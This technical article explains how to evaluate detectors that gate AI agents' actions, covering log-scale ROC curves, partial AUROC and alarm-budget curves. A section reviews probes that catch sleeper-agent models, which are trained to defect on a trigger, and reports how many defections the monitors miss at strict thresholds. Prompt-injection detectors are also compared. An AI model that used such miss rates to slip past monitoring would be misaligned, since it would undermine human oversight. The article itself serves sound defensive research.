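Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to always publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, and treat the TPR at one FPR as an optional summary. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 1% share the leftmost hundredth of the plot, where readers can't tell a good detector from a useless one. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, each tenfold step has the same width, so FPRs below 1% take up three fifths of the axis.

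With both axes logarithmic, chance performance is still the diagonal. A curve's height above it shows the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is how many times more harmful actions the gate catches than it would by stopping the same share of actions at random. A detector that catches 30% of harmful actions at an FPR of 1% does thirty times better than chance, so its curve at that point is about one and a half tenfold steps above the diagonal. At an FPR of 0.1%, detectors B and C catch 0.04% and 46% of harmful actions, so their curves are about three tenfold steps apart.

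The plot also has limitations. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a detector's curve disappears at FPRs where it catches nothing. With 1,000 harmless actions, the curve can't start below an FPR of 0.1%, and its left end is jagged because each of the first few steps is a single action. TPRs of 90% and 99% nearly coincide at the top of the plot, though a detector with a 90% TPR misses ten times as much. When misses matter most, it is better to plot the miss rate on the logarithmic axis.

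### The probes for sleeper agents

*PSA*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes the same practice for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It asks anyone presenting a classifier that detects misalignment to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and to draw the ROC curve on log-log axes. The author comes from differential privacy, a field that gives mathematical guarantees about what a data release can reveal. The post argues that rare events matter a lot in alignment, as they do in privacy, and that published privacy attacks became easier to compare once researchers adopted the convention.

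The post's example is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to "defect", for instance by writing insecure code or insulting the user. Anthropic trained linear probes on the activations of such models to predict when they were about to defect. The training data consisted of generic pairs, such as the question whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no, and contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes' AUROCs were above 99%.

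*PSA* points out that AUROCs this close to 1 no longer distinguish between good probes. A reply under the post reports a TPR of about 26% at an FPR of 0.1%, 89% at 1% and 97% at 5%, along with a log-log version of the main plot. If a monitor with these rates checks 10,000 harmless responses, it can catch about nine in ten defections while raising 100 false alarms. If the operator can handle only ten false alarms, it catches about one in four.

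The operator would not have learned this from an AUROC of 0.99. If the scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would mean TPRs of 58%, 83% and 95% at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The probes' TPRs are slightly higher at 1% and 5%, but less than half as high at 0.1%. The reply doesn't include the number of harmless samples used, and the figure at 0.1% needs thousands to be reliable.

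Catching 26% of defections may be more useful than it sounds, because a model that defects once will probably do so again. If each defection had an independent 26% chance of raising an alarm, ten defections would have a 95% chance of raising at least one. Independence is doubtful, though, because a probe that misses one defection may miss all others of that kind. A later paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, raises another doubt, that simple probes may be enough for these models because the models are too simple. Defection is also a different target from harmful misprediction, so none of this shows that an uncertainty signal would do as well.

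### False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, who try to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data, often fix the true-positive rate instead. They lower the threshold until it catches 95% of the anomalies and report the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm at that threshold. A lower share is better, and random scores give about 95%. An operator can use this metric to see how many false alarms come with catching nearly all anomalies, whereas TPR at 1% FPR is the share of anomalies caught within a fixed false-alarm budget.

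TPR at a fixed FPR and FPR at a fixed TPR can lead to opposite conclusions about the same signal. The signal described earlier gives very high scores to 30% of harmful actions and random scores to all other actions. It catches 31% of harmful actions at 1% FPR, which is respectable. But to catch 95% of them, it has to stop 93% of harmless actions, which is almost as bad as random scoring.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, report the FPR at 95% TPR for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduce a fault a third of the way into each episode and compare each detector's scores after the fault with its scores at the same moments of a clean run. The best detector for each fault has an AUROC of 0.919 when an engine control is stuck and 0.927 when every movement is exaggerated. But to catch 95% of the faulty moments, the stuck-control detector raises alarms on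 51% of the clean ones, and the exaggerated-movement detector on 17%. At a 51% false-positive rate, a gate on an agent that takes 1,990 harmless actions a week would needlessly stop about a thousand of them.

A detector that does well at 95% TPR can also do poorly at a strict threshold. The detector with the 17% rate measures how badly a learned model predicts the spacecraft's next state, and Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score it had given to held-out clean data. At that threshold, the first alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault, when only 334 steps remained. A detector based on statistics of recent movements had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised its first alarm after 27 steps. Its threshold was less strict, so some of its speed may come from false alarms.

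Fixing the TPR is right when a miss is intolerable and a false alarm does little harm. *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers* gives the example of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which wanted a classifier for text in which somebody gets injured and was happy to discard a lot of innocuous text as long as it caught nearly every injury. Interrupting an agent halfway through a job is more harmful than discarding a sentence.

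The two measures also require different data. An operator can set the threshold for 1% FPR using scores from harmless actions, which are plentiful in recent logs. Setting the threshold for 95% TPR requires scores from the lowest-scoring harmful actions, so the operator must already have collected many harmful examples.

### One point on a curve

There is no special reason to report the TPR at 1% FPR. Carlini and colleagues use 0.1% and 0.001%, *PSA* proposes 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and other studies use 1%, 5% and 10%. An operator who knows his review budget can choose the FPR to match it. If he has time for thirty reviews a week, he needs the TPR at about 1.5% FPR. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases the choice of metric on whether the user knows the threshold and whether he can judge each case separately or must flag a fixed number. When he knows the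 threshold and must flag a fixed number, it recommends precision and recall among the top-ranked cases. Because harm is rare, recall among the thirty highest-scoring actions is close to the TPR at 1.5% FPR. Benchmark designers don't know the budgets of the people who will use the benchmark, so the TPR at a single FPR is useful only to those whose budget happens to match.

The best detector at one false-positive rate can also differ from the best at a nearby rate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for the task. TF-IDF is a much simpler method that weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. The figures are averages over three ways of splitting the training data.

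| Test prompts | Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Similar to training data | RoBERTa | 0.982 | 55% | 96% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts that look like attacks | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Harmless prompts that look like attacks | TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |

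DeBERTa's true-positive rate is 19 points higher than RoBERTa's at 1% FPR but slightly lower at 5% and 10%. It is higher than TF-IDF's at 1% and 5% but 11 points lower at 10%, and TF-IDF has the higher AUROC.

These flips are weaker evidence than they look. The first test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so 1% of them is less than half a prompt. At 5% FPR, the two models differ by one point, while each varies by five to seven points between splits. The second set has 339 harmless prompts, but DeBERTa's TPR has a standard deviation of 19 points at 1% FPR and 38 at 10%. The ranking of the membership attacks also flips, with Long and colleagues' attack ahead of Sablayrolles and colleagues' at 0.1% FPR and behind it at 0.001%. ROC curves can cross anywhere, so a flip between 0.1% and 1% is always possible. Reporting TPR at several FPRs, on a test set large enough to tell them apart, would show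 whether one occurs.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

The four-step procedure uses the same harmless scores to set the threshold and to measure the FPR. An operator, however, has to set the threshold before seeing next week's actions. If a threshold flags *k* of *n* harmless test actions, and new harmless actions come from the same source, its expected FPR on them is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 test actions and ten allowed alarms, that is 1.1%, barely above 1%. With Akinrele and Gowda's 40 harmless prompts and no allowed alarms, it is 2.4%.

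The larger danger is that the new cases don't come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Jebreel and colleagues measured this effect for LiRA on CIFAR-10 models trained with standard techniques against overfitting. They first set the threshold for an FPR of 0.001% on the attacked model's own data, as most earlier studies had done. Each model has roughly 30,000 images it was not trained on, so 0.001% is less than one image, and the attack made no false positives. They then set the threshold from the scores of the other 255 models, as a real attacker would have to, and the average FPR rose to 0.033%, 33 times the nominal rate. Sampling error alone would give about 0.003%, since a new score exceeds the highest of 30,000 only about once in 30,000 tries, so most of the rise must come from differences between the models. The standard deviation was 0.466%, fourteen times the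 mean, so a few models account for most of the false positives.

If one record in a hundred is a member, the share of the attack's accusations that are correct falls from 100% with the flattering threshold to 67% with the realistic one. The TPR hardly changes, so a paper that reported it at a "0.001% FPR" would not reveal the difference. An operator who sets a gate's threshold on one version of an agent and then upgrades the agent faces much the same problem as the attacker. Locking the threshold on separate data before anyone looks at the test scores exposes the problem, as long as the evaluator reports the actual FPR alongside the TPR.

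## Partial AUROC

Few operators know in advance which FPR they will run at. An operator may have time to review fifteen false alarms one week and ninety the next, which on 1,990 harmless actions gives FPRs from 0.75% to 4.5%. Partial AUROC (pAUC) averages the detection rate over a range like this and ignores the rest of the ROC curve. It comes from medicine, where a mass screening programme has to pay for follow-up tests on every false positive. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to calculate it and tried it on readings of CT head scans.

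### Area, average and pairs

For FPRs from α to β, pAUC is the area under that part of the curve:

$$\mathrm{pAUC}(\alpha,\beta)=\int_\alpha^\beta \mathrm{TPR}(f)\,df$$

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates (FPRs) α and β. With α = 0 and β = 1, it is the full AUROC. The raw area depends on the width of the range, so even a perfect detector gets only 0.1 over 0 to 10%. Dividing by β − α gives the mean true positive rate (TPR) in the range, which is the share of harmful actions a gate will catch on average if it is equally likely to run at any FPR between α and β.

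Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, show that pAUC, like AUROC, measures the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, except that the harmless action comes only from the part of the ranking that the range covers. If no scores are tied,

$$\frac{\mathrm{pAUC}(\alpha,\beta)}{\beta-\alpha}=P\left(s^+>s^-\mid z_\beta<s^-<z_\alpha\right)$$

where *z*<sub>f</sub> is again the score that a share *f* of harmless actions exceed. Over 0 to 10%, each harmful action competes only with the highest-scoring tenth of the harmless ones, which are the actions that would cause the false alarms.

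Partial AUROC misses some ranking errors when its FPR range starts above zero. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.99, ten of 1,000 harmless actions scored higher than every harmful one. The mean TPR is 1 over the range from 1% to 10% FPR, but 0 over the range from 0 to 1%. Starting above zero therefore makes sense only if the operator is sure never to run the gate at an FPR below the start of the range.

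### Estimating the area

With *m* harmful and *n* harmless actions, the estimate over 0 to β is a trimmed count of pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pAUC}}(0,\beta)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i^+>s_{(j)}^-\right],\qquad k=\beta n$$

Here *s*<sub>(j)</sub>⁻ is the *j*-th highest harmless score. The evaluator keeps the *k* highest-scoring harmless actions, counts the pairs the signal ranks correctly, and divides by all *mn* pairs to get the area, or by *mk* to get the mean TPR.

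The ten-action example with fifteen added file reads has five harmful and twenty harmless actions. For a range of 0 to 10%, *k* is 2, and the two highest-scoring harmless actions are C (0.81) and F (0.52). Two harmful actions outscore C and four outscore F, so the signal ranks 6 of 10 pairs correctly. The mean TPR is 60% and the raw area is 0.06.

Without the file reads, there are only five harmless actions, so a range of 0 to 10% covers half of C's strip, and the mean TPR is 40%. Adding easy harmless actions to a test set therefore raises pAUC as well as AUROC.

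The pair count has to include each harmless action or leave it out, so it can't exactly match a range that ends partway through one. With 25 harmless actions, for instance, 10% is two and a half. Software that adds up trapezoids under the curve avoids this by cutting the last one at the edge of the range. In Dodd and Pepe's simulations, the pair count was off by at most 4.3% on average for false-alarm rates of 0 to 10% with 50 cases in each class, and the error became negligible in larger samples.

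In their simulations, the estimate also varied less when they took the cutoff score *z*<sub>β</sub> from the sample than when they used its true value, and they couldn't explain why. This is probably because the number of harmless cases above a fixed cutoff varies by chance from sample to sample, whereas a cutoff taken from the sample always has the same number above it.

Cutting trapezoids at the FPR limit gives misleading results when many scores are tied. In the earlier example, the semantic entropy of ten samples reaches its maximum for 3% of harmless actions. If it also does so for 40% of harmful actions, the trapezoid method gives a mean TPR of 7% between 0 and 1% FPR, even though no threshold on this signal catches any harmful actions in that range.

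An evaluator can also fit a smooth curve to the scores and integrate it. The usual choice is the binormal curve, which detectors A, B and C have. McClish integrated it numerically, and *An Analytic Expression for the Binormal Partial Area under the ROC Curve* (Hillis and Metz, 2012) later gave a formula. Fitting a curve uses the data more efficiently if the real curve has the assumed shape.

Dodd and Pepe simulated a case where the ROC curve isn't binormal. In their simulation, 30% of the positives scored far above the negatives and the other 70% scored just like them, which is almost exactly the signal described earlier that recognises 30% of harmful actions and scores the rest at random. The true area over 0 to 20% FPR is about 0.074. One method of fitting a binormal curve gave 0.044, 40% too low, even though it was fitted only to that range. The pair count had very little bias. They recommend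 the pair count despite a moderate loss of efficiency, and that seems right for a new uncertainty signal, whose ROC curve could have any shape.

### Standardised values for three detectors

A raw area of 0.053 means little to a reader who doesn't know the range. McClish's standardisation puts it on the same scale as AUROC, with chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1:

$$\mathrm{pAUC}_s=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{pAUC}-\min}{\max-\min}\right)$$

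For false-positive rates from α to β, the minimum partial AUROC is the area under the diagonal in that range, (β² − α²)/2, and the maximum is the width of the range, β − α. For a range of 0 to 10%, these are 0.005 and 0.1.

Detectors A, B and C, the invented ones with equal, narrow and wide spreads of harmful scores, all have an AUROC of 0.90. Over 0 to 10% FPR they look like this:

| Detector | Raw pAUC | Mean TPR | Standardised pAUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
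|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (equal spread) | 0.053 | 53% | 0.75 | 30% |
| B (narrow) | 0.032 | 32% | 0.64 | 4% |
| C (wide) | 0.071 | 71% | 0.85 | 61% |
| Random scores | 0.005 | 5% | 0.50 | 1% |

A's area of 0.053 is 0.048 above the minimum of 0.005. That is about half of the possible 0.095, so its standardized partial AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. The three rank in the same order as they do at 1% FPR, an order that AUROC could not provide.

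MedCalc's *Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, a chapter in a statistics program's handbook, recommends reading the standardised value by the same guidelines as an ordinary AUROC and calls 0.856 over 0 to 20% excellent. This is risky, because the standardised value usually falls as the range gets narrower. Detector A scores 0.90 over the whole curve, 0.75 over 0 to 10% and 0.60 over 0 to 1%, so somebody used to AUROCs might call it good, fair or poor depending on the range. Standardised values are comparable only when they cover the same range.

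The bottom of the scale is misleading too. A gate that catches nothing at any FPR up to 10% has a standardised pAUC of 0.47, close to the 0.50 of random scores. Unlike the full AUROC, the standardised value is also not the probability of ranking a pair correctly. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) criticise it for this in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*.

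### One name for several numbers

The pAUC of detector A over 0 to 10% FPR could be reported as 0.053, 0.53 or 0.75, depending on the convention. Dodd and Pepe use the raw area, 0.053. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) and most other papers on training models for pAUC divide the raw area by the width of the FPR range, which gives 0.53. The R package *pROC* computes the raw area and can standardise it to 0.75 on request.

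A raw area is easy to recognise because it cannot exceed the width of the range, but the other two forms are easily confused with each other. A reported pAUC of 0.60 over 0 to 10% could mean that the detector catches an average of 60% of harmful actions across that range, or only 24% if the value is standardised.

The range can also be ambiguous. *pROC* takes it as a range of specificity (one minus the FPR) or of sensitivity (the TPR). An FPR of 0 to 10% is a specificity of 90% to 100%. A user who enters 0 to 0.1 as the specificity gets the area for FPRs of 90% to 100%, where almost any detector has a TPR close to 100%. A paper that reports a pAUC should therefore state the range, the axis and the scaling.

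### Setting a minimum detection rate as well

The area over 0 to 10% FPR includes thresholds at which the gate catches too little to be worth running. Regulators often set limits on both sensitivity and specificity. The World Health Organization, for instance, requires rapid antigen tests for SARS-CoV-2 to have at least 80% sensitivity and at least 97% specificity. Yang and colleagues proposed two-way pAUC, which counts only the area under the ROC curve inside the top left rectangle of the plot, where both limits are met.

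Suppose an operator wants an FPR of at most 10% and a TPR of at least 60%. The region of the ROC plot that meets both limits is 0.1 wide and 0.4 high, so a perfect detector has an area of 0.04. Detector C reaches a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 0.9% and has an area of 0.011. Detector A reaches that TPR only at an FPR of 6% and has an area of 0.002, and B's area is almost zero. In terms of pairs, the measure compares the 40% of harmful actions with the lowest scores, which are the hardest to detect, with the 10% of harmless actions with the highest scores.

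Yang and colleagues estimate the two-way area by counting these pairs, which takes a long time on large datasets, especially when an evaluator repeats the count on hundreds of resampled copies of the data. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* derives it from three areas that standard software already computes: add the partial area over the allowed FPRs to the partial area over the allowed TPRs, then subtract the part of the full AUROC that lies outside the rectangle of forbidden rates. In formula form, for a minimum TPR of *a* and a maximum FPR of β,

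$$\mathrm{pAUC}_{\text{two-way}}=\mathrm{pAUC}_{\mathrm{FPR}}+\mathrm{pAUC}_{\mathrm{TPR}}-\left(\mathrm{AUROC}-a(1-\beta)\right)$$

as long as the curve enters the target rectangle. In that paper's simulations and on two real datasets, the faster estimator also tended to have less bias than the pair count, with the largest improvement in small samples.

The two-way area is zero if the curve never enters the rectangle. With an FPR limit of 1% and a TPR floor of 60%, A and B both score zero, although A catches 30% of harmful actions at the limit and B catches 4%. Two-way pAUC suits an operator with a firm minimum TPR, but it can't rank detectors that all fall below that minimum, as early uncertainty signals may well do.

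### Giving the harmless actions equal treatment

Carrington and colleagues object that pAUC treats the two classes unequally, because it averages the TPR and uses the negatives only to set the limits of the FPR range. Their concordant partial AUC is half the ordinary pAUC plus half the area to the right of the same piece of curve, which reflects the true-negative rate. If an evaluator splits the curve into pieces, the concordant areas add up to the AUROC, and each one equals a count of correctly ranked pairs.

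One study compared classifiers on a breast cancer dataset from Ljubljana, where the task was to predict whether the cancer would return. Over the lowest third of the FPR range, a neural network had a slightly larger raw pAUC than a support vector machine (0.216 against 0.213), but the support vector machine had the larger concordant area (0.495 against 0.480). The support vector machine's curve rose faster at first and was higher at the end of the range, while the network's was higher in between.

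For a gate, the correction has an odd effect. Over a range from 0 to β, a little algebra turns the concordant area into

$$\mathrm{pAUC}_c(0,\beta)=\mathrm{pAUC}(0,\beta)+\tfrac12(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TPR}(\beta)$$

For detector A over 0 to 10%, the first term is 0.053 and the second is 0.316. Most of the total is therefore the TPR at the loosest threshold in the range, multiplied by 0.45. As the range narrows, the measure gets closer to half the TPR at the range's upper edge, because the true-negative rate is above 90% throughout the range and hardly differs between detectors. An operator who caps false alarms has already taken the harmless actions into account and gains little from counting them again. The concordant area is more useful for explaining which part of a curve a detector's AUROC comes from.

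### A range that still averages

pAUC weights every FPR in the chosen range equally. Over 0 to 10%, FPRs below 1% get a tenth of the weight. Because the TPR is lower there, they contribute even less of the area, 4% for detector A and 8% for C. FPRs between 5% and 10% contribute 61% of the area for A, 76% for B and 54% for C. The complaint about AUROC therefore also applies to pAUC, on a smaller scale.

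When two ROC curves cross inside the range, the detector with the larger pAUC can be the worse one at the threshold that matters. For example, a detector D that gives very high scores to 44% of harmful actions and random scores to everything else reaches a TPR of 44% before its first false alarm and then improves slowly.

| Detector | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR | Raw pAUC, 0 to 10% | Standardised |
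|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 57% | 70% | 0.053 | 0.75 |
| D | 44% | 45% | 47% | 50% | 0.047 | 0.72 |

A has the larger pAUC, but an operator with a 1% false-alarm budget would catch about 50% more harmful actions with D. The curves cross at an FPR of just under 3%, and D detects more only below that point.

Over the narrower FPR range of 0 to 1%, D leads with a mean TPR of 44% against 21%. D has the larger partial area as long as the upper end of the range is below a point slightly under 7%. It therefore still leads over 0 to 5%, which would mislead an operator who runs at 4%, where the other detector has the higher TPR. A narrow range limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Reporting the TPRs at a few FPRs inside the range, or plotting the curve on a logarithmic axis, makes the problem easier to spot.

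### Choosing the range

According to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, comparisons of partial areas can depend strongly on the range. A developer with A's scores could report 0 to 10%, a developer with D's could report 0 to 5%, and each would have the larger partial area over the range they chose. MedCalc tells evaluators to choose the range on clinical grounds before the analysis, and describes a later choice as data dredging. The organisers of the KDD Cup 2008, a breast cancer detection contest, set the range for all entrants.

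Dodd and Pepe say the range should depend on the cost of a false positive and the benefit of a true one, and they cite work that uses decision analysis to set the limits. For a gate, the upper limit can come from the largest number of reviews the operator could manage, as in the example of ninety a week. If that number is unknown, the right limit can vary widely. In the cost calculation for detector A, the best FPR fell from 18% to 0.03% as harm became rarer. A benchmark designer who expects users of both kinds would do better to report two or three ranges than one compromise.

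### Whether a narrower range costs statistical power

With 1,000 harmless actions, a false-positive range of 0 to 10% uses the 100 highest-scoring ones, and a range of 0 to 1% uses the top ten. A narrower range would therefore seem to always make differences between detectors harder to establish, and *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* lists low statistical power among the drawbacks of pAUC.

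In *On use of partial area under the ROC curve for evaluation*, Ma, Bandos and colleagues (2013) found that the uncertainty of a partial area (pAUC) can either fall or rise as the range widens, contrary to common belief. In *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve for comparison*, Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015) describe the loss of efficiency for curves that don't cross as "perceived", and consider it one reason researchers don't use pAUC more often.

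Power also depends on how large the difference is, and detectors may differ most within a narrow range. Carrington and colleagues describe how Jiang and colleagues compared a computer with radiologists at telling malignant from benign growths on mammograms. The difference in AUROC was not significant (p = 0.21), but the difference in the area above 90% sensitivity was (p = 0.03). That range restricts the TPR instead of the FPR, but the principle is the same. Detectors A and C are an extreme case, with equal AUROCs but an 18-point difference in mean TPR over 0 to 10% FPR.

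In McClish's CT data, the readings with and without clinical history differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. Averaging over a range dilutes a difference that exists only near one end. An evaluator interested in a specific FPR may therefore get a clearer answer from the TPR at that point, even though it is based on less data.

### Training a model for partial AUROC

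By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a model that learned the likelihood ratio perfectly would maximise AUROC and every pAUC together. In principle, then, we should not need to train a gate's signal specifically to maximise pAUC, even if pAUC is the right measure for the gate. But real models have limited capacity and data, so they may have to give up accuracy in one part of the curve to gain it in another, and the training objective influences where they do so.

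Training a model to maximize AUROC is fairly simple. The number of correctly ranked pairs changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and researchers replace it with a smooth penalty on each pair that grows as the harmless score approaches or passes the harmful one. The set of pairs stays the same throughout training, so the algorithm can use a small random sample of them at each step and still move in the right direction on average.

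pAUC counts only pairs that involve the highest-scoring harmless actions, and each model update may change which actions those are. Random sampling also fails, because the top tenth of a small batch is not a sample of the top tenth of the whole dataset. In a batch with sixteen harmless actions, the top tenth is one or two actions, which could rank far lower in the whole dataset.

Narasimhan and Agarwal solved this for support vector machines, mostly with scores that are weighted sums of the inputs. For a range that starts at zero, the smoothed objective is still convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. For a range that starts above zero, the objective generally isn't convex, so they use a convex approximation. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the ordering of the training examples that the current model handles worst and corrects for it. In most of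 their experiments, it gave a better pAUC than training for AUROC. But it goes through all the data at every step, so it is slow on large datasets.

Yao, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates*, extended the idea to deep neural networks. They use the fact that the total penalty for harmless cases ranked, say, 51st to 500th equals the total for the top 500 minus the total for the top 50. They smooth each of these two totals and then estimate it from small random batches, with the help of an extra variable for each positive case that is trained to approximate the cutoff.

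They trained networks to recognise five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and measured the mean TPR between 5% and 50% FPR on 234 test images. Their method had the highest value for all five conditions, but its gain over the same network trained for AUROC ranged from 0.001 to 0.034, and for four conditions the gain was smaller than the spread of the AUROC-trained network's results. The gains over ordinary training, which penalises each image separately, were larger, from 0.03 to 0.10. Naive batch training for pAUC did much worse than the new method on two conditions, reaching 0.63 against 0.87 for lung consolidation and 0.57 against 0.75 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

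So most of the benefit came from training on pairs at all, and restricting the pairs to a range added little. The 5% to 50% range excludes every threshold that a gate with a small review budget would use, so the gain at 0 to 1% could be quite different. Training for 0 to 1% would also be more sensitive to labelling errors. If a few harmful actions are mislabelled as harmless, a good signal will rank them near the top of the harmless class. They would then make up a large share of the few harmless actions in that range, and training would push their scores down.

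## Alarm budgets and alarm-budget curves

An operator who reads that a detector averages 71% detection between 0 and 10% FPR still has to work out how many alarms that means on a working day. The conversion takes one division. If a gate checks *N* harmless actions a day and the operator can put up with *b* false alarms a day, the highest FPR the gate may run at is

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\max}=\frac{b}{N}$$

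Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 20 of which are harmful mispredictions. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector stops about 10 of the 9,980 harmless actions. At 1% it stops about 100, and at 10% about 1,000. The last three columns show how many of the 20 harmful actions the invented detectors A, B and C, which all have an AUROC of 0.90, would catch on an average day.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Review time at two minutes each | A | B | C |
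|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 minutes | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 33 hours | 14 | 12 | 16 |

Going from 100 false alarms to 1,000 adds 30 hours of review a day. If each harmful action takes 400 minutes to repair, as in the earlier example, the extra catches save about 53 hours with A and 24 with C. The extra reviews save more time than they take with A but not with C, which already catches most of what it can at 100 false alarms.

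An operator's limit normally covers all alarms, because nobody knows which are false until someone reads them. Suppose one person can read 30 a day. With C, the gate can run at an FPR of 0.2%, which gives about 20 false alarms and 10 genuine ones. With A, the 30 alarms include about 3 genuine ones, and with B usually none. Dividing 30 by 9,980 gives an FPR of 0.3% for all three, at which C would raise about 40 alarms a day. For a good detector, the operator should subtract the expected genuine alarms from the limit before dividing.

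### The alarm-budget curve

An alarm-budget curve shows the detection rate on the vertical axis and the number of false alarms on the horizontal axis, counted in the operator's unit, such as alarms per day or per task. For a fixed workload, it is the ROC curve with the horizontal axis multiplied by the number of harmless actions per day, so it adds information about the workload but not about the detector.

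An alarm-budget curve depends on the workload. If the agents' activity doubles to 20,000 actions a day and the reviewers can still handle only 100 false alarms, the FPR has to fall from 1% to 0.5%. C's detection rate then drops from 61% to 56%, and A's from 30% to 22%. The ROC curves stay the same, but both detectors' alarm-budget curves are lower at 100 false alarms.

Computer security researchers began evaluating detectors this way early. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe how eight research groups ran their intrusion detectors on two weeks of simulated traffic from a fictional air force base. Each alert consisted of a time, a target machine and a score for how certain the system was. The evaluators lowered a threshold from 1 to 0 and counted the attacks detected and the alerts that matched no attack. They reported each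 system's highest detection rate at or below ten false alarms a day. At that budget, the best systems detected on average 72% of known, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones.

A count of false alarms per day works even when nobody can say what one "harmless case" is, so the evaluators never had to decide how many harmless events the traffic contained. A year earlier they had labelled every connection and packet, which made it hard for participants to match their alerts to the labels. But the count depends on the network being monitored. Lippmann and colleagues attributed the low counts partly to light traffic and to three weeks of tuning on similar data, and a busier network could produce many more than ten false alarms a day at the same thresholds.

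### Alarms per step and alarms per task

The evaluators counted detections per attack and false alarms per alert, so an attack that set off five alerts was one detection, while five mistaken alerts were five false alarms. An FPR is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it refers to.

For agents, the usual confusion is between steps and tasks. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of harmless steps and a task has ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so 40% of harmless tasks are interrupted at least once. With twenty steps it is 64%. In general, for a per-step rate *p* and *n* independent steps,

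$$P(\text{at least one false alarm})=1-(1-p)^n$$

The steps of a task are rarely independent. An agent working on unfamiliar software may have a high uncertainty score at every step, so its false alarms cluster in the same task. Without independence, the task rate is only known to lie between *p* and *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger). It is at least *p* because a task with an alarm on its first step already counts, and at most *np* because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. For ten steps at 5%, the task rate can be anything from 5% to 50%.

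The same range applies to the 10,000-action day. Suppose the actions belong to 500 tasks of twenty steps each and the gate raises 100 false alarms, an FPR of 1% per step. If the alarms fall in as few tasks as possible, they cover every step of five tasks and interrupt 1% of tasks. If each alarm falls in a different task, they interrupt 100 tasks, or 20%. If alarms are independent across steps, they would interrupt about 18% of tasks.

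To keep the rate for a twenty-step task at 1%, the operator solves 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.01, which gives

$$p=1-0.99^{1/20}\approx 0.0502\%$$

The upper limit *np* gives almost the same per-step FPR, 1%/20 = 0.05%, and it holds whatever the dependence between steps. So 0.05% per step is always safe, though it may be stricter than necessary if false alarms cluster. At that FPR, C catches 42% of harmful actions, compared with 61% at 1%, and A catches 7% instead of 30%. A benchmark that reports the TPR at 1% FPR per step is therefore too optimistic for an operator who wants to interrupt only 1% of tasks.

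Task length also varies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per step, a task of 100 independent steps has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the longest tasks, which may be the ones left to run overnight, are the most likely to stall. To avoid guessing how dependent the steps are, an operator can measure the false-alarm rate per task directly, using the highest score in each harmless task as that task's score. Gao (2026) does much the same in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for monitors that read a model's activations.

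Medical imaging has a curve for each of these two units. A radiologist can mark any number of spots on one scan. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per scan. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans, notes that its horizontal axis has no upper limit. The alternative FROC curve keeps only the highest-rated false mark on each scan, so its horizontal axis is the share of scans with at least one false mark and ends at 100%. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* uses the alternative FROC curve for software that searches brain scans for lesions, because the area under it is bounded and can serve as a summary.

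An alarm-budget curve in false alarms per task is close to a FROC curve, with tasks in place of scans. In the example with 500 tasks, the gate raises 0.2 false alarms per task, but it may interrupt anywhere from 1% to 20% of tasks, depending on how the alarms are spread. The axis should show the share of tasks interrupted if the reviewer looks over a task once and lets the rest of it run, since the work then grows with the number of tasks flagged. If every alarm stops the agent again and the reviewer has to find his place each time, the work grows with the number of alarms, and false alarms per task is the better measure.

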